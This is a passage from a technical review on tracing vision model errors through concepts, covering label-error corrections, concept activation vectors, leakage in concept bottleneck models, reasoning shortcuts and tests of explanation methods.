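| Detector mostly misses the people whom the labeller overlooked | 40% | 14% | 18.4% |
| Clothing is harmless, but the wrongly added people are hard to detect | 5% | 19% | 29.1% |

The correction makes the third result worse. The quality check would not detect this because the denominator is 0.556 in all three cases, and a hand check of 60 labels would not detect it because $p$ and $q$ are also the same.

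The third case may be common in driving data. The hand checks by Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest that CLIP recognised only 30% of the brightly dressed pedestrians in BDD100k, which contains many night scenes, and labelled the rest as wearing dark clothes. In Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, it recognised 23%. The weaknesses that the search reports for driving and rail models depend on labels like these.

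Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption does not always hold in their experiments. Their full formula is exact because it includes two further terms, which depend on how much the miss rate differs between correctly and incorrectly labelled people. In the second case, these terms would add the missing 21.6 points. The method leaves them out because estimating them takes a lot of human work. In the example, a sample of 60 "absent" labels would contain only two or three people in dark clothes, far too few to estimate a miss rate.

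An engineer could avoid the assumption by having people label the detector's misses instead of a random sample. In the second case, a person who looked at all 85 misses would find 40 people in dark clothes. Dividing 40 by the total number of people in dark clothes gives the true miss rate. She can estimate that total from the precisions, since 0.6 × 100 + 0.044 × 900 ≈ 100. The second term needs a larger sample than 60, but with about 600 checked "absent" labels the total would typically be off by only 8 people, which puts the miss rate between 37% and 43%. This works only if people can still see the clothes in the pictures the detector got wrong.

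### Tests with simulated labels

To test the correction, Gannamaneni and colleagues generated a table of 200,000 examples with nine yes/no attributes. They planted higher error rates for certain attributes and combinations, then added a second set of attribute columns with simulated labelling mistakes. They ran the search on the observed error rates, on the corrected rates, and with both lists merged, and compared the results with a search on the true attributes. About 30 of the 162 candidate groups were truly weak. They repeated this 100 times for each of three label qualities:

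| Label quality | Precision of "present" | Precision of "absent" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | All versions found practically the same groups as the search on true attributes |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 | Observed gaps were much too small, and the merged list found far more of the weak groups than the uncorrected one |
| Bad | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 | The uncorrected search found only a few groups with very high error rates, while the merged list found most of them along with more false ones |

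The corrected error rates were either close to the true ones or too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that, for safety, overestimating an error rate is better than underestimating it. That is reasonable for a single weakness, but a team with a limited budget also has to decide which weakness to fix first, and an overestimate can lead it to choose the wrong one.

The tests confirm that the algebra works, but they reveal little about shared blind spots, because the researchers simulated the labelling mistakes independently of the errors. The "bad" labels are also unusual, since a real labeller is more likely to be uninformative than reliably wrong. The two precisions of these labels never add up to more than 1, so the attribute is at least as common among examples labelled "absent" as among those labelled "present". An engineer could improve such labels by swapping them, and the formula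 in effect does this when its denominator is negative.

### Tests on CelebA

CelebA provides a harder test because CLIP's mistakes there are real and the annotations reveal the true error rates. The model under test was again the image classifier that often failed on people with hats. These are the seven groups at the top of the merged list:

| Group | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
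|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Hat, not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Hat, female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hat, young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hat, no eyeglasses | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Hat, no goatee | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hat, not bald | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The correction recovers most of the difference between 0.38 and 0.69 for women with hats, but it overshoots for the other six groups, by 18 points for people without beards. On average, the corrected rates are 10 points from the true rates, while the observed rates are 16 points from them.

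The correction did not improve the order of the seven groups. Women with hats, truly the weakest group, ranked first among the seven before the correction and third after it. The uncorrected search also found all seven, in places two to eight. Over the top 60 groups, the merged list contained every truly weak group but also some false ones.

The overshooting suggests that the independence assumption fails on CelebA, and the group "hat, not bald" confirms it. The annotators put 9,795 photographs in this group, and the classifier got 44% of them wrong, compared with about 3.6% of all other photographs. CLIP put 15,501 photographs in the group. Even if these included all 9,795 that the annotators put there, the other 5,706 should have brought the error rate down to about 29%, but it was 32%. So the classifier must either do unusually badly on the photographs that CLIP wrongly labels "hat", or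 do worse on the hats that CLIP recognises than on those it misses. Either would make the correction overshoot. Both models might mistake headscarves or hair ornaments for hats. The annotators may also have missed some hats, which would make the "true" rates slightly wrong too.

The uncorrected search ranked people with hats and pale skin first. CLIP is very poor at recognising pale skin. In the 2023 test, it labelled about half of the faces pale, while the annotators had marked only 4%. Better captions would probably not solve this, because even a linear classifier trained on the annotations could not separate pale faces from others in CLIP's embedding. People also disagree about who counts as pale. The check on the denominator discarded the group, and none of the six weakest groups according to the annotations involves pale skin. Without the check, the team might have collected pictures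 of pale people in hats when the hats alone were the problem. However, discarding the group does not show that the model works well on pale people, and a safety engineer would need better labels to find out.

### The choice of example images

A concept activation vector is also a learned labeller, since it comes from a classifier trained on example images. Researchers usually take these images from a *probe dataset*, a collection with annotated concepts that is separate from the vision model's training data.

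Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one classifier of 365 kinds of scene with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They first predicted the model's outputs from the concepts annotated in each dataset. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They then used each dataset to name 123 neurons, and 60 got very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

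They also used each dataset to learn concept activation vectors for the same 32 concepts. Most of the classifiers worked well, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers suspect this is because the datasets have different mixes of images. For example, 12% of Pascal's images contain dogs, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k's.

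Chance could also explain part of the difference. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) showed that the variance of a vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images used to learn it, so halving the typical deviation takes four times as many images. More images don't solve the whole problem, because *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) found that a vector can depend strongly on the fairly arbitrary choice of which images represent the absence of the concept.

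In the counterfactual search by Abid and colleagues, the concept blamed for an error may therefore change with the example images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. To explain errors at night, an engineer should probably also include night scenes both with and without the concept, because otherwise the direction for "dark clothing" may partly represent the darkness of the scene.

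High accuracy does not prove that a vector represents its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained an ordinary classifier for "horse" and collected horse-free images that it had wrongly labelled "horse". They then trained a second classifier to separate these from other horse-free images. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way, without any examples of the concept, recognised the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. Abid and colleagues kept any concept with an accuracy of at least 70%, so they could have kept a vector learned this way.

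The test slightly exaggerates the problem. The first classifier was trained on images of horses and was used to choose the images for the second, so that choice may have passed on some information about horses. Still, the two vectors for each concept had an average similarity of 0.62, which suggests that the ordinary classifiers also rely heavily on things that often appear alongside the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking which parts of an image a vector responds to, since a "horse" vector that responds to the fence is a poor basis for explaining an error.

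### Concepts that are harder to learn than the label

The explanation "the model predicted a bathroom because it saw a toilet" assumes that the model can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this kind of assumption by comparing how well models learn concepts and classes. They used average precision, which is high if a model ranks images with a concept or class above those without it, and adjusted the scores as if concepts and classes were equally rare. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and the five main concepts in the explanation all scored lower, from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. In the bird data, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

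The strict adjustment makes these figures look worse than they are. If a concept appears in one image out of 200, a classifier that detects it in 80% of the images that contain it and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has a precision of only 7%. The comparison also favours the classes, because their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, whereas the concept scores come from linear classifiers on the features of a network trained for another task. Using features from a scene network made no significant difference, but neither test measured how well a network trained on the concepts themselves would do.

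Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This may be too strict, since a model that overlooks many toilets could still use the ones it recognises to identify bathrooms. It is still a useful warning, because a model that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets must often be using something else, such as tiles or lighting. Adding toilets to its training images may then do little for the bathrooms it gets wrong.

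## When a model's internal concepts do not match their names

A concept bottleneck model can rely on information other than its named concepts, even if people annotated every concept in its training data. Training on these annotations pushes the concept encoder to give high values where a concept is present and low values where it is absent, but the encoder can still put other information into the same values.

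A model's internal concepts can fail to match their names in several ways. A concept's graded value, such as 0.6 or 0.9, can give the label predictor information beyond whether the concept is present, which researchers call *leakage*. The encoder can also infer a concept from other concepts or object parts that usually accompany it, for instance by guessing the colour of a bird's bill from its legs. A model that learns mainly from labels can confuse two concepts that lead to the same label, such as a red light and a pedestrian, which both mean "stop". Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*.

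### An error that the concept check misses

Suppose a model must distinguish bird species A and B, which both have a wing bar (a pale stripe across the wing). The concept "has wing bar" is true for every bird, so it should not help the model tell them apart. But during joint training, the encoder learns to output about 0.9 for species A and 0.6 for species B, and the label predictor learns to predict A when the value is above 0.75. If a bird of species B then gets 0.8, the model misclassifies it as A.

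| Bird | Annotated value | Predicted value | Label | Label after setting the value to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical A | 1 | 0.9 | A | A |
| Typical B | 1 | 0.6 | B | A (now wrong) |
| Misclassified B | 1 | 0.8 | A (wrong) | A (still wrong) |

An auditor who checks the concept finds nothing wrong, because 0.8 rounds to 1 and the bird does have a wing bar. Replacing the value with the annotated one doesn't correct the error, so the auditor would attribute it to the label predictor or the concept list. The list does lack a concept that separates the species, but this bird was misclassified because the encoder wrongly detected some unnamed feature, perhaps the shape of the tail, and the auditor cannot tell which. The middle row shows the problem, because the same replacement turns every correctly labelled B into an error.

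Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a formula from earlier work that an auditor can apply to each concept:

$$L_i = \frac{I(y;\hat c_i)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(y;c_i)}{H(y)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the annotated value, $\hat c_i$ the predicted value and $y$ the label. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the concept value reduces that uncertainty. A negative result counts as 0. If there are equally many birds of each species, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The annotated value is the same for all birds, so it provides no information. If 10% of each species fall on the wrong side of 0.75, the predicted value provides at least 0.53 bits, and the score is at least 0.53 instead of 0. A second formula compares pairs of concepts in the same way. Low scores do not prove that a model is clean, because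 two values can reveal the label together even if neither does so alone.

Moreau and colleagues applied both formulas to a model that sorts news articles by their text and pictures. When the model detected a concept poorly, that concept leaked more information about the label. Concepts that leaked information about the label also tended to leak information about other concepts. However, the "true" concept values came from other models, so some of the apparent leakage may be due to mistakes in those values.

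### The dispute over leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the evidence for leakage to two 2021 papers. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded concept values let a label predictor use information about the label or other concepts.

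Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the design itself is at fault, because training requires each internal value to contain all the information about its concept but not to exclude other information. To measure this excess, they left some attributes off the concept list and trained small networks to predict them, first from the annotated concepts alone and then from the concepts plus the model's internal values. They define leakage as the improvement from adding the internal values, as a share of the total uncertainty about the omitted attributes.

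| Images | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, bottleneck model | Accuracy, bottleneck model | Accuracy with yes/no concept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 100% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 91.1% | 89.9% |

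The last column comes from a variant that passes only yes/no values to its label predictor, which leaves little room for leakage. On MPI3D, every model identified the listed concepts perfectly, but those concepts are enough to predict only about a quarter of the labels. The ordinary bottleneck model must have used unnamed information to predict the other three quarters. If it got one of those labels wrong, an auditor would find every concept value correct.

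The evidence from photographs of birds and animals is weaker. The accuracy gap is only one or two points, and the measured leakage is small. The leakage might be small because the listed attributes largely determine the species, and therefore the omitted attributes, which leaves little other information to leak.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage occurs but denies that it is always harmful. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to the listed concepts will be inaccurate. In one experiment, two models had to identify bird species with only 22 named concepts. The first was independently trained and had little leakage. The second also had 500 unnamed values, and its training added a penalty for predicting the wrong species when the values of all 22 concepts were replaced with the annotated ones.

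The first model was 47.6% accurate and the second 73.3%, although they detected the named concepts almost equally well (93.9% and 93.7%). The second model also responded well when the researcher replaced its concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the unnamed information supplies what the concept list lacks (sufficiency) and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that an intervention overwrites (localization).

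To compare how the models use concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga looked at the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, while two training runs of the first model shared 4.45. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.01.

These results strongly support leakage as a way to improve accuracy, but they are less reassuring for someone who has to locate errors. The overlap shows which inputs have the largest weights, but 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The detection score only measures whether images with a concept get higher values than images without it, so it would not reflect the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 in the wing-bar example. If the first model's accuracy is roughly what the 22 concepts can support, about a third of the second model's correct labels, and probably many of its errors, depend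 on unnamed information.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That is true, but errors are easier to locate in a model without leakage. If all its concept values are right and the label is wrong, the error comes from the label predictor or the concept list. In the model with 500 unnamed values, the encoder may also have misread an unnamed feature.

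### When a correct replacement makes things worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that correcting concept values can increase a model's average loss by any amount, even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

Correcting a concept's value can make a correct prediction wrong. In a hypothetical arthritis model, the grade is the sum of a bone-spur value and an unnamed value. On X-rays from one scanner, the encoder always misses the spurs and outputs 0 instead of 1. Through training, the unnamed value has come to depend on the scanner and adds the missing 1, so the grade is right. If an auditor corrects the spur value to 1, the unnamed value still adds its 1, and the grade is too high.

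Verghese and colleagues looked for this effect in bird models with unnamed values. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, it reduced the loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss at some point rose above its value before any correction. Corrections also did harm more often when the listed concepts explained less of the label.

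The 91.2% figure makes the problem look worse than it is because it counts any increase at any step, however small. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054. Random orders also create combinations that no real bird has, which the researchers acknowledge could cause some of the harm. Correcting related concepts together would avoid part of that harm. However, these figures are averages over many images, and a small average can hide large changes in a few of them.

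An auditor who replaces one concept at a time to locate an error is making these partial corrections. When the auditor replaces a concept's value with the true one, the label may get worse even though the encoder misread the concept, or it may become correct only because the replacement upset a balance between the concept and an unnamed value. Before attributing an error to a concept, the auditor should therefore check that the same replacement usually helps on other images where the encoder made the same mistake.

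### Reading one part of an object from another

Even a value that contains no extra information about the label can come from the wrong part of the image, because modern vision networks mix information from the whole image into the values for each region. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this effect within single objects. They divided birds and faces into parts and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes from the network's values for each part. They then subtracted the score for the wrong parts (such as predicting bill colour from the wing) from the score for the right part (predicting it from the head).

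The researchers did this in two ways. In the first, the network processed the whole image and they picked out the values for each part afterwards. In the second, the network processed each part in isolation, so no information could travel between parts. The gap between right and wrong parts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows for three of the networks:

| Network | Birds, whole image | Birds, isolated parts | Faces, whole image | Faces, isolated parts |
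|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

When the networks processed whole faces, the wrong part was almost as informative as the right one. Isolating the parts made the gap between right and wrong parts four to seven times larger, so most of the information in the wrong part must have reached it inside the network. For birds, the gap is small even with isolated parts, because the colours of a bird's head and wings are correlated.

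Aniraj and colleagues measured how often the part that best predicted a finding in a chest X-ray overlapped with the area that radiologists had marked. In a network trained on chest X-rays, isolation raised this share from 0.53 to 0.62. More than half of the gain came from pneumothorax (air around the lung), where the share rose from 0.40 to 0.90. The scores for pneumothorax are all multiples of a tenth, so they are probably based on about ten images.

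These experiments used general-purpose networks with simple classifiers on top, and a trained concept bottleneck model could behave better or worse. If it behaves similarly, its errors will occur mainly on images where attributes that usually appear together do not. Suppose an encoder judges bill colour partly from the legs, and a bird has a black bill but unusually pale legs. The encoder gives "black bill" a low value, and correcting that value fixes the label. The auditor is right that the model got the bill wrong, but more pictures of black bills won't help unless they include birds with pale legs. A heat map centred on the bill would not reveal that the encoder relies on the legs, because the network's values at that location also contain information about them.

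### Wrong concepts that give the right label

Some models combine a learned encoder with a fixed rule, such as "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". Developers often train these models on the labels alone and expect the rule to force the encoder to learn the right concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show why this can fail. They define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

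Their method for counting shortcuts is easy to apply to the traffic rule. A scene can contain a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. When it contains neither, the encoder has to output "neither", or the car would stop. In each of the other three situations, it can output a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the car will stop correctly. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every label right, and only one of them matches the true concepts.

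| What constrains the encoder | Ways to get every label right |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 27 |
| Labels and annotated pedestrians | 4 |
| Labels and both concepts annotated | 1 |
| Labels only, but each concept can depend only on its own object | 1 |

More data of the same kind does not help, since all 27 ways are correct in every situation. In a test on adding handwritten digits, Marconato and colleagues included every possible pair of digits in the training data. Of the models that learned to add almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the type of model. When the researchers forced the model to read each digit separately, none learned a shortcut. This separation was not enough when the training data contained only some of the pairs, and it is harder to arrange in a street scene, where the objects are not neatly separated.

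The researchers then turned to BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from driving videos. Its training set has about 16,000 frames, with 21 yes/no concepts and four possible actions, as *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 for a perfect model:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
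|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, plus a penalty that encourages varied concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and annotated concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Annotated concepts only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Annotating the concepts raised the concept score by 21 points, to about the level the encoder reached when it learned only the concepts. The action score fell by about 3 points, so a team that compared only action scores would choose the model with the worse concepts. Without annotations, the model reported a single combination of concepts for many different situations that required the same action.

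Missing labels can also make a concept differ from its name. Concept supervision did not help with left turns, because the concepts needed for the manoeuvre were wrongly marked as absent in many frames. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows a frame with pedestrians in view that lacks the label "pedestrian" because they did not make the car stop. An encoder trained on such labels may learn "pedestrian in the way" instead of "pedestrian". Some of the low concept scores may also be due to these labels rather than to shortcuts.

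A shortcut makes it hard to choose a repair. Suppose a car normally stops for pedestrians because its encoder classifies them as red lights, and one day it fails to stop for a pedestrian. Replacing the concept values will correctly trace the error to the encoder. But if the team then adds training pictures of pedestrians labelled only "stop", the encoder may just get better at classifying pedestrians as red lights.

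The shortcut causes no wrong action until the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine using the same encoder in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then ignore pedestrians too. BDD-OIA contains no such cases, so *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides a generator of artificial traffic scenes for testing them.

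### Attributes that follow the wrong class

In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) used predicted attributes to explain errors they had deliberately caused. They made small, carefully chosen changes to images until a classifier gave the wrong label. In one case, the classifier mistook a painted bunting, which has a blue head and a red belly, for a herring gull, and the predicted attributes changed to "white head" and "white belly". When the researchers used an object detector to find the predicted attributes in the altered images, it found only those that the true and wrong classes share.

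The set-up would produce much the same pattern whether the classifier predicted "gull" because it detected a white head or the attributes merely repeated the label. The attribute predictor used the attacked classifier's own features, and the researchers had trained it with one list of attributes per class, so every bunting had the same values. Suppose there were only these two classes and the features put the bird 90% of the way from bunting to gull. The predictor would then score "white head" at about 0.9 and "blue head" at about 0.1, whatever the head looked like.

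The choice of attributes also makes this result more likely. For each altered image, Gulshad and colleagues picked the attributes whose predicted values most exceeded those of the true class. A bunting tends to lack these attributes, so it isn't surprising that the detector could not find them in a picture of one. The detector may also have missed some that were there, and the researchers give examples but no counts.

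Their accuracy figures show that the attributes did not always repeat the error. With the smallest changes, the bird classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 31%. A second classifier, which chose the species with the closest attributes, fell only from 76.9% to roughly 57%. So for at least a quarter of all images, the attributes still matched the right species best although the first classifier was wrong. In these cases "white head" can't explain the error, because the attributes as a whole still fitted the bunting best.

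To find out whether an attribute explains an error or only restates the wrong label, an auditor can compare images that received the same wrong label. If the "white head" score is high for all of them, whether or not the bird's head is pale, the attribute adds no information beyond the label. If the score is higher for birds with paler heads, it carries some information about the image and is worth testing as a cause. The paleness of the heads should be judged by people, or at least by a model that doesn't share the classifier's features.

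### Signs of a mismatch

An auditor with annotated concepts can check for these problems without retraining the model under test:

- Train a separate label predictor on the annotated concepts alone. If the model is much more accurate than this predictor, it uses information that the concepts do not contain.
- Among images with the same annotated value for a concept, compare the predicted values across labels. In the wing-bar example, the two species form separate groups at 0.9 and 0.6.
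- Replace concept values on correctly classified images. If true values often make the label wrong, the label predictor depends on something in the values besides the concepts.
- Cover another part of the object, such as the legs, and see whether the value for the bill changes.
- Count how often the model reports each combination of concepts for each true combination, including on images with the right label. If several true combinations produce the same report, the model may have learned a shortcut.

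None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Covering an object makes it look unusual, which can itself change a concept's value. A separate label predictor can do badly because it had too little training data.

### Remedies and what they cost

Each mechanism calls for a different remedy. The table gives the effects and costs that the researchers measured:

| Remedy | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
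| Pull each concept's values towards one fixed number for "present" and another for "absent" (Almudévar and colleagues) | Leakage in the bird model fell from 3.8% to 2.8% at a medium setting and 2.4% at a strong one | Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 77.4% or 73.5% |
| Process object parts in isolation (Aniraj and colleagues) | The gap between right and wrong parts of faces rose from 0.017 to 0.167 | About twice the computation |
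| Penalize partial corrections that increase the loss, in addition to Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty (Verghese and colleagues) | Orders with a harmful step fell from 91.2% to 51.4% | Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 78.1% |
| Train on annotated concepts as well as actions (Marconato and colleagues) | The concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5 | The action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2, and people have to annotate the concepts |

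In the wing-bar example, the first remedy would pull both 0.9 and 0.6 to the same number. The model could then no longer separate the two species, and its accuracy would fall to 50%. Similarly, on MPI3D, the strong setting removed all measured leakage and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. An auditor can see from this drop how little the concept list explains, and the team can then look for the missing concept and add it.

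Independent training also limits leakage, because the label predictor never learns from the encoder's graded values. It has the same drawback when the concept list is incomplete, as it did in the bird model with 22 concepts.

If the team needs the accuracy that unnamed values provide, it can at least make them respond to corrections. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to learn how concepts and unnamed values vary together. When someone corrects the concepts, the model shifts the expected unnamed values from $\mu_r$ to

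$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $z_c$ are the concept values before and after the correction. $\Sigma_{cc}$ describes how the concepts vary together, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ how the unnamed values vary with them. In the arthritis example, correcting the missed spur could then also reduce the extra 1 that compensated for it. The researchers report better accuracy than competing models with incomplete concept lists, while corrections remain effective.

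One correction now changes several values, so a corrected label no longer shows that the named concept was responsible for the error. An auditor should repeat the correction with the unnamed values held fixed and see whether the label still changes.

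## Testing whether the named attribute caused the error

Two methods can give different reasons for the same errors. Konforti and colleagues applied two methods other than their own to a classifier's errors on women's faces from CelebA. One returned "native" and the other, Domino, returned "man". Since the classifier had to distinguish men from women, "man" may just repeat the wrong label. The table lists several ways an engineer can test such explanations, roughly from weakest to strongest.

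| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often the method names the attribute on correct predictions | The attribute comes up more often with errors | Something that accompanies the attribute may be the cause |
| Run the method on a control model | The explanation depends on this model, not just on the images | This particular error may have another cause |
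| Plant a fault and look for it | The method can find faults of this kind | Natural faults may be harder to find |
| Edit only the attribute in the image | The edit changes the prediction | The editing tool may have changed something else |
| Collect new images | The weakness exists outside the test set | Other conditions may differ too, unless the images come in matched pairs |
| Repair the model and measure again | Acting on the diagnosis reduces errors | Any extra training might have helped |

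The order is only a rough guide. A careful edit can be better evidence than a hundred new photographs taken in different weather.

### Correct predictions and control models

The easiest test is to run the method on images that the model got right. The counterfactual search by Abid and colleagues works on these without modification. If the search returns dark clothing for 60% of the missed pedestrians and 55% of the detected ones, that result does little to explain the misses.

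A large difference is also weak evidence that the attribute caused the errors. In the invented test set from the beginning, 28% of the missed pedestrians and 8% of the detected ones wore dark clothes, so dark clothing would pass this test even though night caused the extra misses. The test can also fail to flag a real cause. A model that recognises waterbirds by the water uses water both when it is right about a duck and when it is wrong about a sparrow on a lake, so the difference may be small.

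A control model is a similar model without the suspected fault. For a natural error, the engineer usually has to train one on data in which the attribute and the label are unrelated. If the method names dark clothing just as often for the control model, the explanation probably comes from the images or from the method. For example, the search by Abid and colleagues named water for most bird images even when nobody had planted that link.

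### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in the training data, in the model and in the images it received after training. They then checked whether heat maps revealed them:

| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| All birds had a sky behind them and all dogs a bamboo forest | The maps highlighted the background |
| 10% of the training images had the wrong label | The maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as when its label was right |
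| Layers of a trained network lost their weights | Several kinds of heat map barely changed when the upper layers were reset |
| A network received images unlike its training data | The maps often resembled those of a network trained on such images |

The heat maps revealed one of the four faults fairly well. The researchers also briefly tried TCAV, a score that Kim and colleagues built on concept activation vectors. TCAV is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept's vector raises the class score. It seemed able to detect the background, but the researchers cautioned that it needed much more testing.

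Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One of their tasks was to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of a single class. To check whether a model relied on this signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

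Testing whether a heat map exposes a fault requires a sound model as a control. In a dog-breed task, the researchers compared heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the simplest kind of heat map, the similarity was 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one, which ignored the tag. The faulty model's score therefore isn't enough to show that the map exposed the fault.

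TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the list of concepts, but it struggled with the blur even when it was listed. When the planted signal was not on the list, the scores of the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and sound models, though a test on a short list of concepts can easily miss a difference. An engineer with an unexplained error usually doesn't know whether the cause is on her list.

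*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this pessimism. It proposes comparing all types of explanation by how well they separate faulty from sound models when the planted signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. But even if the two models' explanations differ measurably, a person who sees only the faulty model's explanations may not notice anything wrong.

### What people conclude from explanations

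Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. They clearly rejected the models with wrong training labels or lost weights, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely cited the heat maps. They were less certain about the model that relied on backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model.

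Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about. Someone tracing an error already knows that the label is wrong, so noticing this doesn't help her find the cause.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. These were the median recommendations:

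| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no unwarned participants conclusively rejected the faulty model, and that among the warned participants only those given TCAV scores did. However, the median ratings that participants with TCAV scores gave the sound and faulty models differed by one point with or without the warning. The warning may just have made these participants stricter about both models. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

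More recent studies of concept explanations give little reason to assume that people read them correctly. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether an explanation suggested that the model had used the background of the scene. The paper concludes that concept explanations might not allow people to draw valid inferences about what a model represents internally. An engineer who overlooks the background in such an explanation would miss the kind of fault that Adebayo and colleagues planted.

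*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people studied a classifier's predictions together with explanations and then had to predict its decisions. They did worse with uninformative explanations than with no explanation.

In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked concepts that a model should not use. The instructions warned them about spurious correlations, using wolves and snow as an example, and the researchers had added potentially spurious concepts to the list in advance. This made the task easier, because participants knew what kind of fault to expect and the concept responsible might already be named. Furby (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found no earlier work showing that people improve the joint performance of human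 and model by overwriting concept values.

### Editing the image

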